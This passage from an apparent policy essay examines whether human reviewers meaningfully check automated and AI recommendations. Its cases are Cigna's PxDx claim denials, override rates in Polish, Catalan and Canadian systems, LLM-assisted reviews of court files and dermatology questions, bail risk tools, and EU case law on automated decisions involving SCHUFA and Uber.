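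He thinks AI is doing something different from what clerks have always done, because clerks apply legal reasoning to facts in a world they have some experience of, while generative AI is "merely a next-token predictor", which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. He also thinks a legal opinion should reflect real intellectual and emotional engagement with the case, and that software does not feel what losing benefits would mean to the claimant.

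This part of his argument is open to question. An office can test whether a program's account of the law is accurate, regardless of how the program produces text. The appeal to empathy may also overstate how much empathy the existing system offers. The Atlanta clerk worked from written filings, and a referee with hundreds of unemployment appeals may not feel empathy in many of them. A claimant who needs rent money might prefer a correct ruling this week to a compassionate one next month.

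Pasquale's other reply is that where the law requires the decision-maker to consider the arguments personally, as it did in *Tickner v Chapman*, the official has to think about what the applicant said, no matter how good the summary is or who wrote it. This is the stronger argument, and it doesn't depend on what software can understand, but it applies equally to human clerks' work. A judge who signs a clerk's draft unread fails the requirement just as badly as one who signs a chatbot's.

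The disagreement is about what reasons are for. If they are meant to tell the applicant why she lost and help a court find mistakes, machine-written reasons are enough as long as they are accurate and match the actual grounds for the decision. If they are also meant to show that a responsible person listened to her, machine-written reasons are not enough on their own. In an unemployment appeal, the claimant has testified at a hearing and the decision affects whether she can pay her bills, so Pasquale's demand that a person work through her main arguments seems reasonable. The referee could still use software to find the relevant law or tidy up the prose.

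### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, offers a clearer example than any public agency of how short a machine-assisted review can become. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on its PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had listed tests and treatments with the diagnoses that justified each one. When a claim didn't match the list, the system flagged it for denial and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

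Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors used this method to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that 50 denials took ten seconds. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. Spending a minute on each would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

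Cigna's reviews had to be short to save money. Former executives said that a conventional denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost about as much, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay for them. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It was then paying for every such test without looking at the patient's file, and it estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than the cost of a conventional review, so the plan made financial sense only if doctors spent almost no time on the files.

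Before Cigna introduced PxDx, it was in effect rubber-stamping the claims in patients' favour. This was sensible for small sums, since an unnecessary payment cost the company less than checking the claim would have. PxDx made denials cheap, and patients then bore the cost of mistakes. They could appeal, but in one document Cigna estimated that only 5 percent would.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records didn't show a previous deficiency, which is hard to show without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. One case doesn't establish an error rate, and neither would the number of successful appeals, because so few people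 were expected to appeal.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. In a later statement printed in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, it said that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm" and resembled processes that its competitors and the federal Medicare agency had used for years. ProPublica says Medicare's automatic system rejects claims for wrong coding but not on medical grounds.

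In its formal answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx was an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Whatever Cigna calls it, PxDx is a very simple code-matching program. It is much simpler than the one in Nevada, but it still produces recommendations that a doctor can approve unread.

Cigna gives its fullest defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. It says its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. It also says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, and that its doctors could review claims efficiently because its coverage policies already reflected the medical evidence. This last point has some merit. If a policy covers a test for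 five diagnoses and the claim lists a sixth, a doctor may not need long to see the mismatch.

But if the policy settles the matter, the doctor's signature adds nothing, and a computer could send Cigna's denial. California law allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. Like the rule that a judge must sign a search warrant, this one presumably exists so that a qualified person will use her judgment.

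Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna read this as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that this reading conflicted with the plain language of the plans (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). It also reasoned that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

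At that stage the court had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. The court also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits. Three of the six patients lost their remaining claims because they didn't rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx had never processed their cases. The court let the other three pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, and let two of them also pursue a claim under California's unfair competition law.

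No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the parties filed in August, names only two remaining patients. By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties asked the court to let them question the company's last corporate representative in mid-October and to set October 29, 2026, as the deadline for the patients' request to represent a wider class. A similar case, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut.

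Both individual doctors and the company have been blamed in this affair. ProPublica published the doctors' names and monthly totals, and they look a little like Elish's crumple zone, since other people designed the list and the process. But the patients sued the company. An institution can't always avoid blame by pointing to the person who signed, especially when its own documents show how little time that person spent.

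### Mistakes that repeat, and records that expose them

A judge can ask her clerk why he left out a witness. He may remember that he found the witness unconvincing, or admit that he ran out of time. If it keeps happening, she can stop relying on him. A referee can ask a chatbot why its draft left out a witness, but the fluent answer she gets is more generated text and may not describe what produced the draft. She also can't replace the program, because the department chose it and signed the contract.

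The supplier is answerable to the department, which can demand corrections, withhold approval or cancel the project. The department abandoned a separate plan to use AI for invoices after deciding that it wasn't delivering the promised benefits. But this control does little for a claimant who receives a wrong ruling. She may not know that software drafted it, because the project doesn't require her consent.

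Software can also repeat the same mistake across a whole office. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. If twenty clerks wrote them, the mistakes will probably vary, and a claimant's chance of suffering one depends partly on which clerk handled her file. If one program wrote them all, the error rate is the same, but the 100 wrong drafts might include those of every claimant who left a job because of illness.

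A repeated mistake in software is easier to fix once somebody finds it. The department can correct how the software treats illness and reopen the affected cases, whereas it would have to speak to each of twenty clerks separately. But it has to treat a successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider fault. If it pays only the claimant who complained, the other 99 wrong rulings stand.

Consistency is an advantage when the rule is right. Utah's judges differed so much in strictness that police officers sometimes waited for a favourable one. A program that treats similar files alike would give them no reason to wait. An office would have to check that its program is consistent, because generative AI can give different answers to the same question.

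Software is also easier to test before anyone relies on it. A court can't ask a new clerk to redecide a thousand old cases before starting work, but Nevada ran old appeals through its system and found that it was citing the wrong law. Such tests are only useful if the answers are scored reliably, though. Nevada's contract measured accuracy by whether state workers thought the decision was correct, and people who have just read a persuasive draft may be too ready to agree with it.

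Computer systems often keep records of the human review as well. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. The company used the scorecards to track output, and reporters later used them as evidence of how little time the doctors spent. Few offices that work on paper could have produced a figure like 1.2 seconds. But outsiders can use such records only if they can obtain them, which in Cigna's case took a leak.

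### Which reasons for trusting a clerk apply to software

An official may have several good reasons to sign a subordinate's work without a second look, and a record of accuracy is the one that applies most easily to software. If a program has done well on a large sample of cases like the current ones, as judged by people who hadn't seen its answers, she has at least as much reason to rely on it as on a clerk with a good record. She would need new evidence whenever the supplier changed the model or a different kind of case began to arrive, because the program's accuracy could then change more suddenly than a clerk's habits usually do.

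Deferring to a recommender because it knows more is harder to justify when the recommender is software. In Baker and Kornhauser's model, the principal affirmed many decisions because the agent had seen something she hadn't, such as how a witness behaved. In Nevada, the referee may know more than the software, because she watched the witnesses and the software has only a transcript, which may contain mistakes. The software may still be better at finding an obscure regulation, which would justify relying on it for the law while the referee decides for herself whom to believe. A single draft that combines the two makes it harder for her to treat them separately.

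The argument from motivation doesn't apply to software. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate worked harder when his superior was too busy to interfere, but a program doesn't. The threat of an override, which restrained Baker and Kornhauser's agent, has no effect on a program either. Overrides improve the software only if someone collects them and uses them to change it, which is another reason to want Nevada's investigations of disagreements.

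The people who build and buy the software respond to incentives. Google had to reach a 90 percent success rate, as judged by state workers. If the department measured success in live appeals by how often referees agreed with the drafts, referees who signed every draft unread would produce a score of 100 percent.

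## How reviewers respond to automated recommendations

A referee who checks a drafted ruling can fail by signing a wrong draft or by changing a right one. Signing a draft despite evidence that it is wrong is called automation bias. The earlier formula for the value of review depends on both *d*, the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong recommendation, and *f*, the chance that she changes a right one to a wrong one. Offices that monitor their reviewers at all usually track the override rate, which counts both kinds of change together.

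### Override rates in working offices

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, the questions sounded open-ended but had fixed answers, including 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. The program put 2 percent of people in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

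The Ministry of Labour meant the program to be advisory but also wanted job centres to make decisions in a more standard way. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that, in early statistics, clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. Clerks rarely overrode it mainly because they were short of time, but they also worried about getting into trouble with their supervisors if anyone later challenged a decision.

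If the program gave at least 5 percent of people the wrong profile, the clerks corrected fewer than one in five of those mistakes, even if every override was correct. It would be remarkable, though possible, for an interview with fixed answers to produce profiles that were 99 percent accurate. But the override rate may understate how often clerks disagreed, because a clerk who disliked a result could have recorded a different interview answer instead of overriding the profile. The government withdrew the program after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that it violated data protection standards.

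Catalonia's prisons still use RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend after release. Eleven years after the tool was introduced, AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reported that 750 people used it daily. Staff made the final decision, and their evaluations seemed to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases.

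Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied the tool, says it has been in use for about 15 years. He describes it as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than prison officials. If officials would be stricter on their own but nearly always agree with the tool, it may be changing their minds, or the officials and the tool may differ in only a few cases. Catalonia's justice department told the newspaper Ara that an external audit it commissioned in 2023 found the tool's predictive capacity "robust". Two academics who found mismatches in some predictions have proposed changing what the tool counts as a risk factor.

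Canadian prison staff override their tool much more often. A custody rating scale proposes a security level for each prisoner, and its proposal matched the final level 75 percent of the time, according to a February statement on openparliament.ca (2023). For Black prisoners, staff chose a lower level than the scale in 16 percent of cases and a higher one in 9 percent. Staff clearly feel free to disagree with the scale, but judging whether they improve on it requires knowing which recommendations were wrong.

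### Language models in court and in medicine

The Superior Court of Los Angeles County reviews as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases, in which the creditor asks to win because the defendant never responded. Its attorneys take about four minutes on average to check each case against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. Four percent had defects that should have prevented judgment entirely, such as a debt too old to sue over, and another 10 percent needed a smaller award. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should have prevented judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds the researchers checked.

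Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that uses a language model to label each legal requirement as satisfied or not, and supports each label with quotations copied from the file. They trained 66 law students and gave each twelve cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students, chosen at random, had the assistant.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 12.8 seconds less, a reduction of about a quarter. They needed about 37 seconds per requirement, or a little over four minutes for the seven requirements in the study, which is close to the time the court's attorneys have now.

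Aided students made both kinds of mistake less often than unaided students. They rejected the case in nine of the eleven reviews where it had a fatal defect, compared with eight of eleven for unaided students. They wrongly rejected 9 percent of the cases without such a defect, compared with 18 percent for unaided students. I trust the drop in wrongful rejections more, because the other improvement is a difference of one review.

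The assistant alone was about 93 percent accurate, averaged across the seven requirements. Students who used it were about 94 percent accurate, a difference that may be due to chance. They caught most of its mistakes, which alone should have added more than three points, so they must also have changed roughly 3 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones. Their rates of catching mistakes and spoiling correct answers are close to those of the careful reviewer in the earlier worked example.

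Doctors did worse as reviewers in an experiment by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw a response with cited sources from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and writes a reply with a language model, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

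That is a large improvement, but the published counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5 percent of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting all its recommendations.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong | 92 | 31 | 61 |

The doctors corrected 34 percent of CORA's wrong answers and changed about 10 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. Their review left 128 mistakes, whereas accepting every answer unread would have left 92. CORA gave seven times as many right answers as wrong ones, so to reduce mistakes the doctors needed to be more than seven times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one, and they were only about three times as likely.

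This is a weak argument for approving a machine's diagnoses without reading them, because the questions came from public collections that the language model may have seen in training. A version of CORA built on the same family of models answered only 62 percent of questions correctly when they described patients from reports published after its training, although those questions were open-ended, which makes the scores harder to compare. If the doctors had corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates on these newer questions, their review would have raised accuracy by about six percentage points.

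The doctors had also committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, which may have made them reluctant to change their own. People who start from the machine's answer may defer to it more. In a small study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT first gave an incorrect answer in 13 instances, and participants' final answers agreed with it in nine of them.

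### Bail judges and risk scores

Courts have used simpler software for longer. When an American judge decides whether to release someone before trial, a risk tool may use recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history to estimate the chance that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a systematic review of six of these tools. Given one person who went on to miss court or be arrested again and one who didn't, the tools gave the first person the higher risk score between 64 and 73 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so judges have good reason to disagree with the tools sometimes.

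Testing whether a judge was right to disagree with an automated recommendation is difficult because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang addressed this problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, so the people lenient judges release help to show how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. The study covers 62 judges in one American city. Its data start in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

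Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random. A reviewer who overrides at random is as likely to change a right recommendation as a wrong one, so *d* equals *f*. The expected gain from review, before counting its cost, is then

*fL*(2*q* − 1)

This is negative whenever fewer than half of the recommendations are wrong, so such a judge would do better by overriding less often, and best by never overriding.

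The formula fits bail only loosely, because a risk recommendation isn't simply right or wrong. Judges may also override for reasons that a measure of misconduct doesn't capture, such as a defendant caring for small children. But many of these overrides were presumably meant to prevent misconduct, and by that measure they mostly failed.

The remaining judges outperformed the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges seem to have been better at choosing which extra information to use. They were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address wasn't a particularly good predictor of later misconduct.

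Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the first randomised field trial of a risk tool with judges, covering 1,891 cases. Judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine factors, followed them 70 percent of the time. The trial found no significant change in how often judges were wrong about who would reoffend.

The 70 percent figure doesn't measure the tool's influence, because judges would have made many of the same decisions without it. The null result could mean that the advice rarely changed a decision, or that it improved some and worsened others. It also doesn't rule out a small benefit.

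Laboratory studies show a pattern much like the doctors'. In a study by Green and Chen, people who received algorithmic advice predicted reoffending better than people without it, but did significantly worse than the algorithm. In another, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the advice.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence on risk tools doesn't suggest over-reliance. They cite Stevenson and Doleac's research on sentencing, in which the influence of automated recommendations decreased over time. This is a fair reading of the studies of judges, but those studies are weak evidence about a Polish clerk who was afraid of a supervisor, because a judge who thinks a risk score is wrong can ignore it without anyone's permission.

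### When the reviewer knows something the software doesn't

Reviewers are more likely to catch a mistake if they have their own information about the case. In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A program showed staff a risk score for each report, and for a time a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The researchers found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

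These staff had the details of the call and could look up the family's records, so they could notice a strange score without knowing that the program had a fault. This is some of the best evidence that people can catch machine errors in ordinary work, because nobody planted the faults for an experiment. But it concerns one office and one kind of fault, and staff might have missed scores that were wrong in a less noticeable way.

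Extra information can also bring in prejudice. The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term selective adherence for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. In their experiment with 904 participants in the Netherlands, published in 2023, people showed this tendency whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert.

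The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and didn't find selective adherence. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm had wrongly accused many parents of fraud. The researchers suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result might have been different a few years earlier, and selective adherence could return as memories fade.

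None of their experiments found automation bias, but they tested whether people followed an algorithm more than a human expert giving the same advice. That comparison would not detect a reviewer who follows both too readily. An office that replaces clerks' drafts with software may therefore see no increase in deference, but its reviewers may not have been catching enough mistakes before.

Stevenson and Doleac's sentencing research, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, found that judges departed from automated advice by giving Black defendants longer sentences. This suggests bias but doesn't prove it, since the judges may have known things that the researchers didn't. If overrides do follow a stereotype, the average override rate won't show the harm, because a reviewer might correct mistakes against one group and leave the same mistakes in place for another.

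### Explanations and citations

An explanation can help a reviewer find a flaw in a recommendation, but it can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025) with 228 people who screened 48 early-stage innovations. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* describes them as 72 experts and 156 community screeners. Some worked without AI, some saw only a recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

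Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19 percent more likely than those without it to agree with its recommendation, especially when it recommended rejection. The findings on decision quality are less settled. In 2025, the researchers reported that AI recommendations led to better decisions than unaided screening, with or without a rationale. But *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes a later version in which only the recommendations without a rationale improved decisions. The same recommendations with a rationale didn't, even though screeners followed them more often. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that the AI persuaded screeners to go against an expert panel and pass up promising innovations.

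The later result makes sense if a plausible rationale persuades reviewers whether or not the recommendation is right. Reviewers who read one then reject fewer right recommendations, which lowers *f*, but also accept more wrong ones, which lowers *d*. Whether an office benefits depends on how often the software is wrong.

In Chanda and colleagues' study, sources that seemed to support CORA's answer both helped and misled doctors. Before giving a final answer, each doctor judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's. When the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched to CORA's answer 77 percent of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34 percent otherwise. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one source seemed to support CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if none did.

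This comparison is limited because it rests on fewer than fifty decisions and supportive-looking citations weren't assigned at random. Doctors already convinced by CORA may have rated its sources more generously, although they were instructed to keep the two judgments separate.

Supportive citations were still a useful signal on the whole. On the questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 93 percent of the time when most of them saw support in at least one source, and 66 percent of the time otherwise. It is therefore reasonable for a doctor to trust an answer more when its sources seem to support it, but this habit fails in exactly the cases where the doctor's own judgment was better.

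Citations may have helped more in the Los Angeles experiment because the questions were easier to check. If the assistant cites a filing for the claim that the last payment was on December 4, 2022, the reviewer can open the page and check the date. A medical article, however, can describe a disease accurately without establishing whether a particular patient has it. Participants in both experiments saw sources as well as conclusions, but the law students could often check the conclusion against the source.

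### Hurry, rare errors and blame

Field evidence suggests that time pressure contributes to rubber-stamping, but it doesn't isolate the effect. Polish clerks lacked time, and attorneys in Los Angeles have four minutes for files that average about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues gave all the students the same ten-minute limit, so their experiment can't show how much a shorter limit would reduce accuracy. They suspect that with less time, unaided reviewers would miss more defects, which would make the assistant more valuable.

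The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that more reliable AI makes it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. Suppose checking a draft takes effort that a reviewer values at $5, and she catches half of the mistakes in the drafts she checks. To make checking worth her while, she would need a reward of more than $100 per mistake caught if one draft in ten is wrong, and more than $1,000 if one in a hundred is wrong.

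Most offices don't pay such rewards, but the reviewer faces a similar choice. After two hundred good drafts, she has learned that checking usually finds nothing. "Falling Asleep at the Wheel", Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's field experiment with recruiters, also found this kind of problem. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises it as a case in which impressive AI performance hid a weakness, because the recruiters relied on the AI too much.

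Reviewers may also follow advice to protect themselves. The earlier example of blame assumed that a mistake has worse consequences for an official if she made it against the software's advice, and research on bail supports that assumption. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright thinks the results fit the explanation that the recommendation reduces the judge's liability for a mistake.

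This finding and the randomised trial's null result can both be true. Albright looked at whether advice changed decisions in marginal cases, while the trial's null result was about the accuracy of decisions. A recommendation can sway an undecided judge without making her decision more accurate.

Elections give judges another reason to worry about blame. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly after the election, and pretrial misconduct barely changed.

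A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice a week before an election risks bad press, while few voters will hear about someone she jailed unnecessarily. Public scrutiny made these judges follow the tool's recommendations more often but did not make the public noticeably safer. An agency that responds to a scandal by watching its reviewers more closely could get the same result.

### How often reviewers fix or spoil a recommendation

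The studies give only rough values for *d* and *f*. The figures below for the law students and doctors follow from the published results. The judges' entry is a rough approximation based on the finding that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

| Reviewers | Recommendations that were wrong | Wrong ones corrected (*d*) | Right ones spoiled (*f*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law students in Worledge and colleagues | About 7% | More than half | About 3% |
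| Doctors in Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 34% | 10% |
| Most bail judges in Angelova and colleagues | Unknown | About the same as *f* | About the same as *d* |

Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because the tasks differed. The law students checked specific facts against a file, and their review probably helped slightly. The doctors answered hard questions from their own knowledge, and the bail judges predicted human behaviour, which people do badly. Reviewers seem most useful when they can check the answer directly or know something relevant that the software lacks. They tend to do harm when they have only their own guess to go on and the software's guess is better.

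Even a good *d* and *f* from an experiment may not hold in an office. Mistakes were fairly common in both language-model experiments, but if only one draft in 200 contains a mistake, a reviewer may stop looking, and her *d* would fall. Her *f* would probably fall too, because she would spoil fewer correct drafts. With software this accurate, reviewing less closely could improve the results, except in the rare cases where a missed mistake does terrible harm.

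Experimental participants also have little to lose by disagreeing. A law student who rejected the assistant's label did not have to answer to a supervisor or face a backlog the next morning. Court staff have handled hundreds of debt cases, and that experience may help them recognise a bad one quickly, or it may have made them used to approving cases without much scrutiny.

The design of a field trial can also affect its results. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who pays more attention to algorithmic advice as more of her cases come with it. If real judges behave this way, a trial that gives them advice in only some cases will understate how much they would defer to it if every case came with it. The model would need testing with judges.

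The Los Angeles experiment is a rare one that can be compared with the office it imitates. Law students working without any software rejected eight of eleven cases with a fatal defect, while the court had rejected none of the six in its sample. The numbers are small, and the students had a checklist, had up to ten minutes a case and knew that they were being studied. But they were beginners with 80 minutes of training, and they checked the same legal requirements as the court's staff. If the court had based its estimate of *d* on the students, it would have expected its reviewers to catch about four of the six defective cases.

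## When the law counts a person as having taken an automated decision

A reviewer who misses most defects may still satisfy the law. Rules on automated decisions mostly depend on whether a person had a real part in the decision, and seldom on whether her part improved it. In the European Union, a company that lets software make an important decision alone needs a special legal ground and must explain to the person affected how the software works. Those extra duties may not apply if an employee made the decision with the software's help.

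### A credit score that was already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on contract or consent, the person has at least the right to have a human step in, to give their side and to contest the decision.

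European regulators' guidelines prevent companies from escaping the rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve". *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a note on Dutch case law, explains that human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Authority and competence are easy to establish from a job description and a CV, but they do not ensure that the person considers each case. Cigna's medical directors presumably had both when they denied claims in bulk.

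It is harder to say who decided when one company runs the software and another signs off on the result. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to repay by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics. OQ asked to see her data and to have some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions.

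The Court read Article 22 as requiring a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. On the score's effect, the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases. Since the lender "draws strongly" on the score, the Court held that producing the score was itself the decision.

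The Court also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would be unable to get an explanation of the score. SCHUFA wouldn't owe one because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't give one because banks generally don't know how the agency calculates scores. In Samaha's terms, the Court considered actual power rather than just formal authority. Scoring of this kind is now unlawful in the EU unless an exception in Article 22 covers it.

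According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, it was less clear that a score could be a decision, and the Court settled the point by relying on the German court's description of how lenders use scores. The same score could therefore count as a decision or only as advice, depending on whether the lender follows it, and an agency may not know which lenders do.

The overall override rate can hide this kind of dependence. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them with low scores. It refuses 196 of the 200, and it also refuses 150 of the other 800 because the applicants earn too little. The bank has departed from the score in 154 cases, or 15 percent, which looks like independence. But only 2 percent of applicants with low scores got a loan, so a low score practically determined the outcome.

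Even the 2 percent doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals, because a loan officer who studied each applicant's debts might have refused the same people. Comparing applicants just above and just below the bank's cutoff score would give better evidence. If their finances barely differ but approvals fall from 80 percent to 5 percent at the cutoff, the score is causing the refusals. OQ couldn't have shown this from her own file, but a regulator could by asking the bank for its records.

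### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

SCHUFA's customers were separate companies, but the ride-hailing company Uber employed its own reviewers. Four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud argued in the Dutch courts that the reviewers made no difference.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, reports that Uber's software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of an operational risk team then took the final step. Internal protocols required them to look beyond the software's information before confirming fraud. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful intervention. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports Uber's claim that a specialised team had thoroughly investigated before each deactivation.

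In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, Uber said its team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. But the court had no examples or figures on drivers the team had contacted after a temporary block and whose accounts it had then kept or closed based on the conversation.

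The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court found that this made real human intervention plausible enough.

An interview is good but imperfect evidence of meaningful involvement. It is good evidence because it leaves a record outside the company's own files and gives the reviewer information the software didn't have. But under this ruling, an interview would probably count even if the employee held it with her mind made up. If another employee studied a driver's trips for an hour without phoning him, the company might struggle to prove it.

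The court also usefully put the burden on Uber to show what its reviewers did, and a written protocol wasn't enough. The drivers needed only to point out that nobody had spoken to them. An American agency in the same position would start with the presumption of regularity in its favor.

The fourth driver, whom Uber had interviewed, didn't get an explanation, though, because a person had been really involved in the decision. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal limited this right to decisions that are automated within the meaning of Article 22. The other three drivers, whose cases nobody had properly reviewed, won an explanation that included the main factors and their rough weights. Metikoš criticises the limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person finally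 takes. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which granted such a request in 2020 although the decision wasn't fully automated.

If a court accepts that a person played a meaningful part in a decision, neither the ban on automated decisions nor the duty to explain them applies. A company that wants to keep its algorithm secret therefore has a reason to put a person at the end of the process.

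The drivers won the right to an explanation but didn't get one quickly. In October 2023 the District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to explain its decisions to two of them, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to do so, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the ADCU, the union that backed the drivers.

The drivers also asked about smaller decisions. The District Court had found that Uber's automatic matching of drivers with passengers didn't affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22. On appeal, the court included ride allocation and pricing among the automated decisions, along with the fraud-probability scores that Ola, a rival company, gave its drivers. Including them makes sense if the effects add up. One bad allocation costs a driver a few euros, but a system that gives him worse rides all year can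 cost him as much as a suspension. Uber makes these decisions in seconds, so nobody could review them one at a time, and requiring a human to sign off on them wouldn't solve the problem. In a later collective action, Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* challenges how the same system allocates rides and sets the pay for them.

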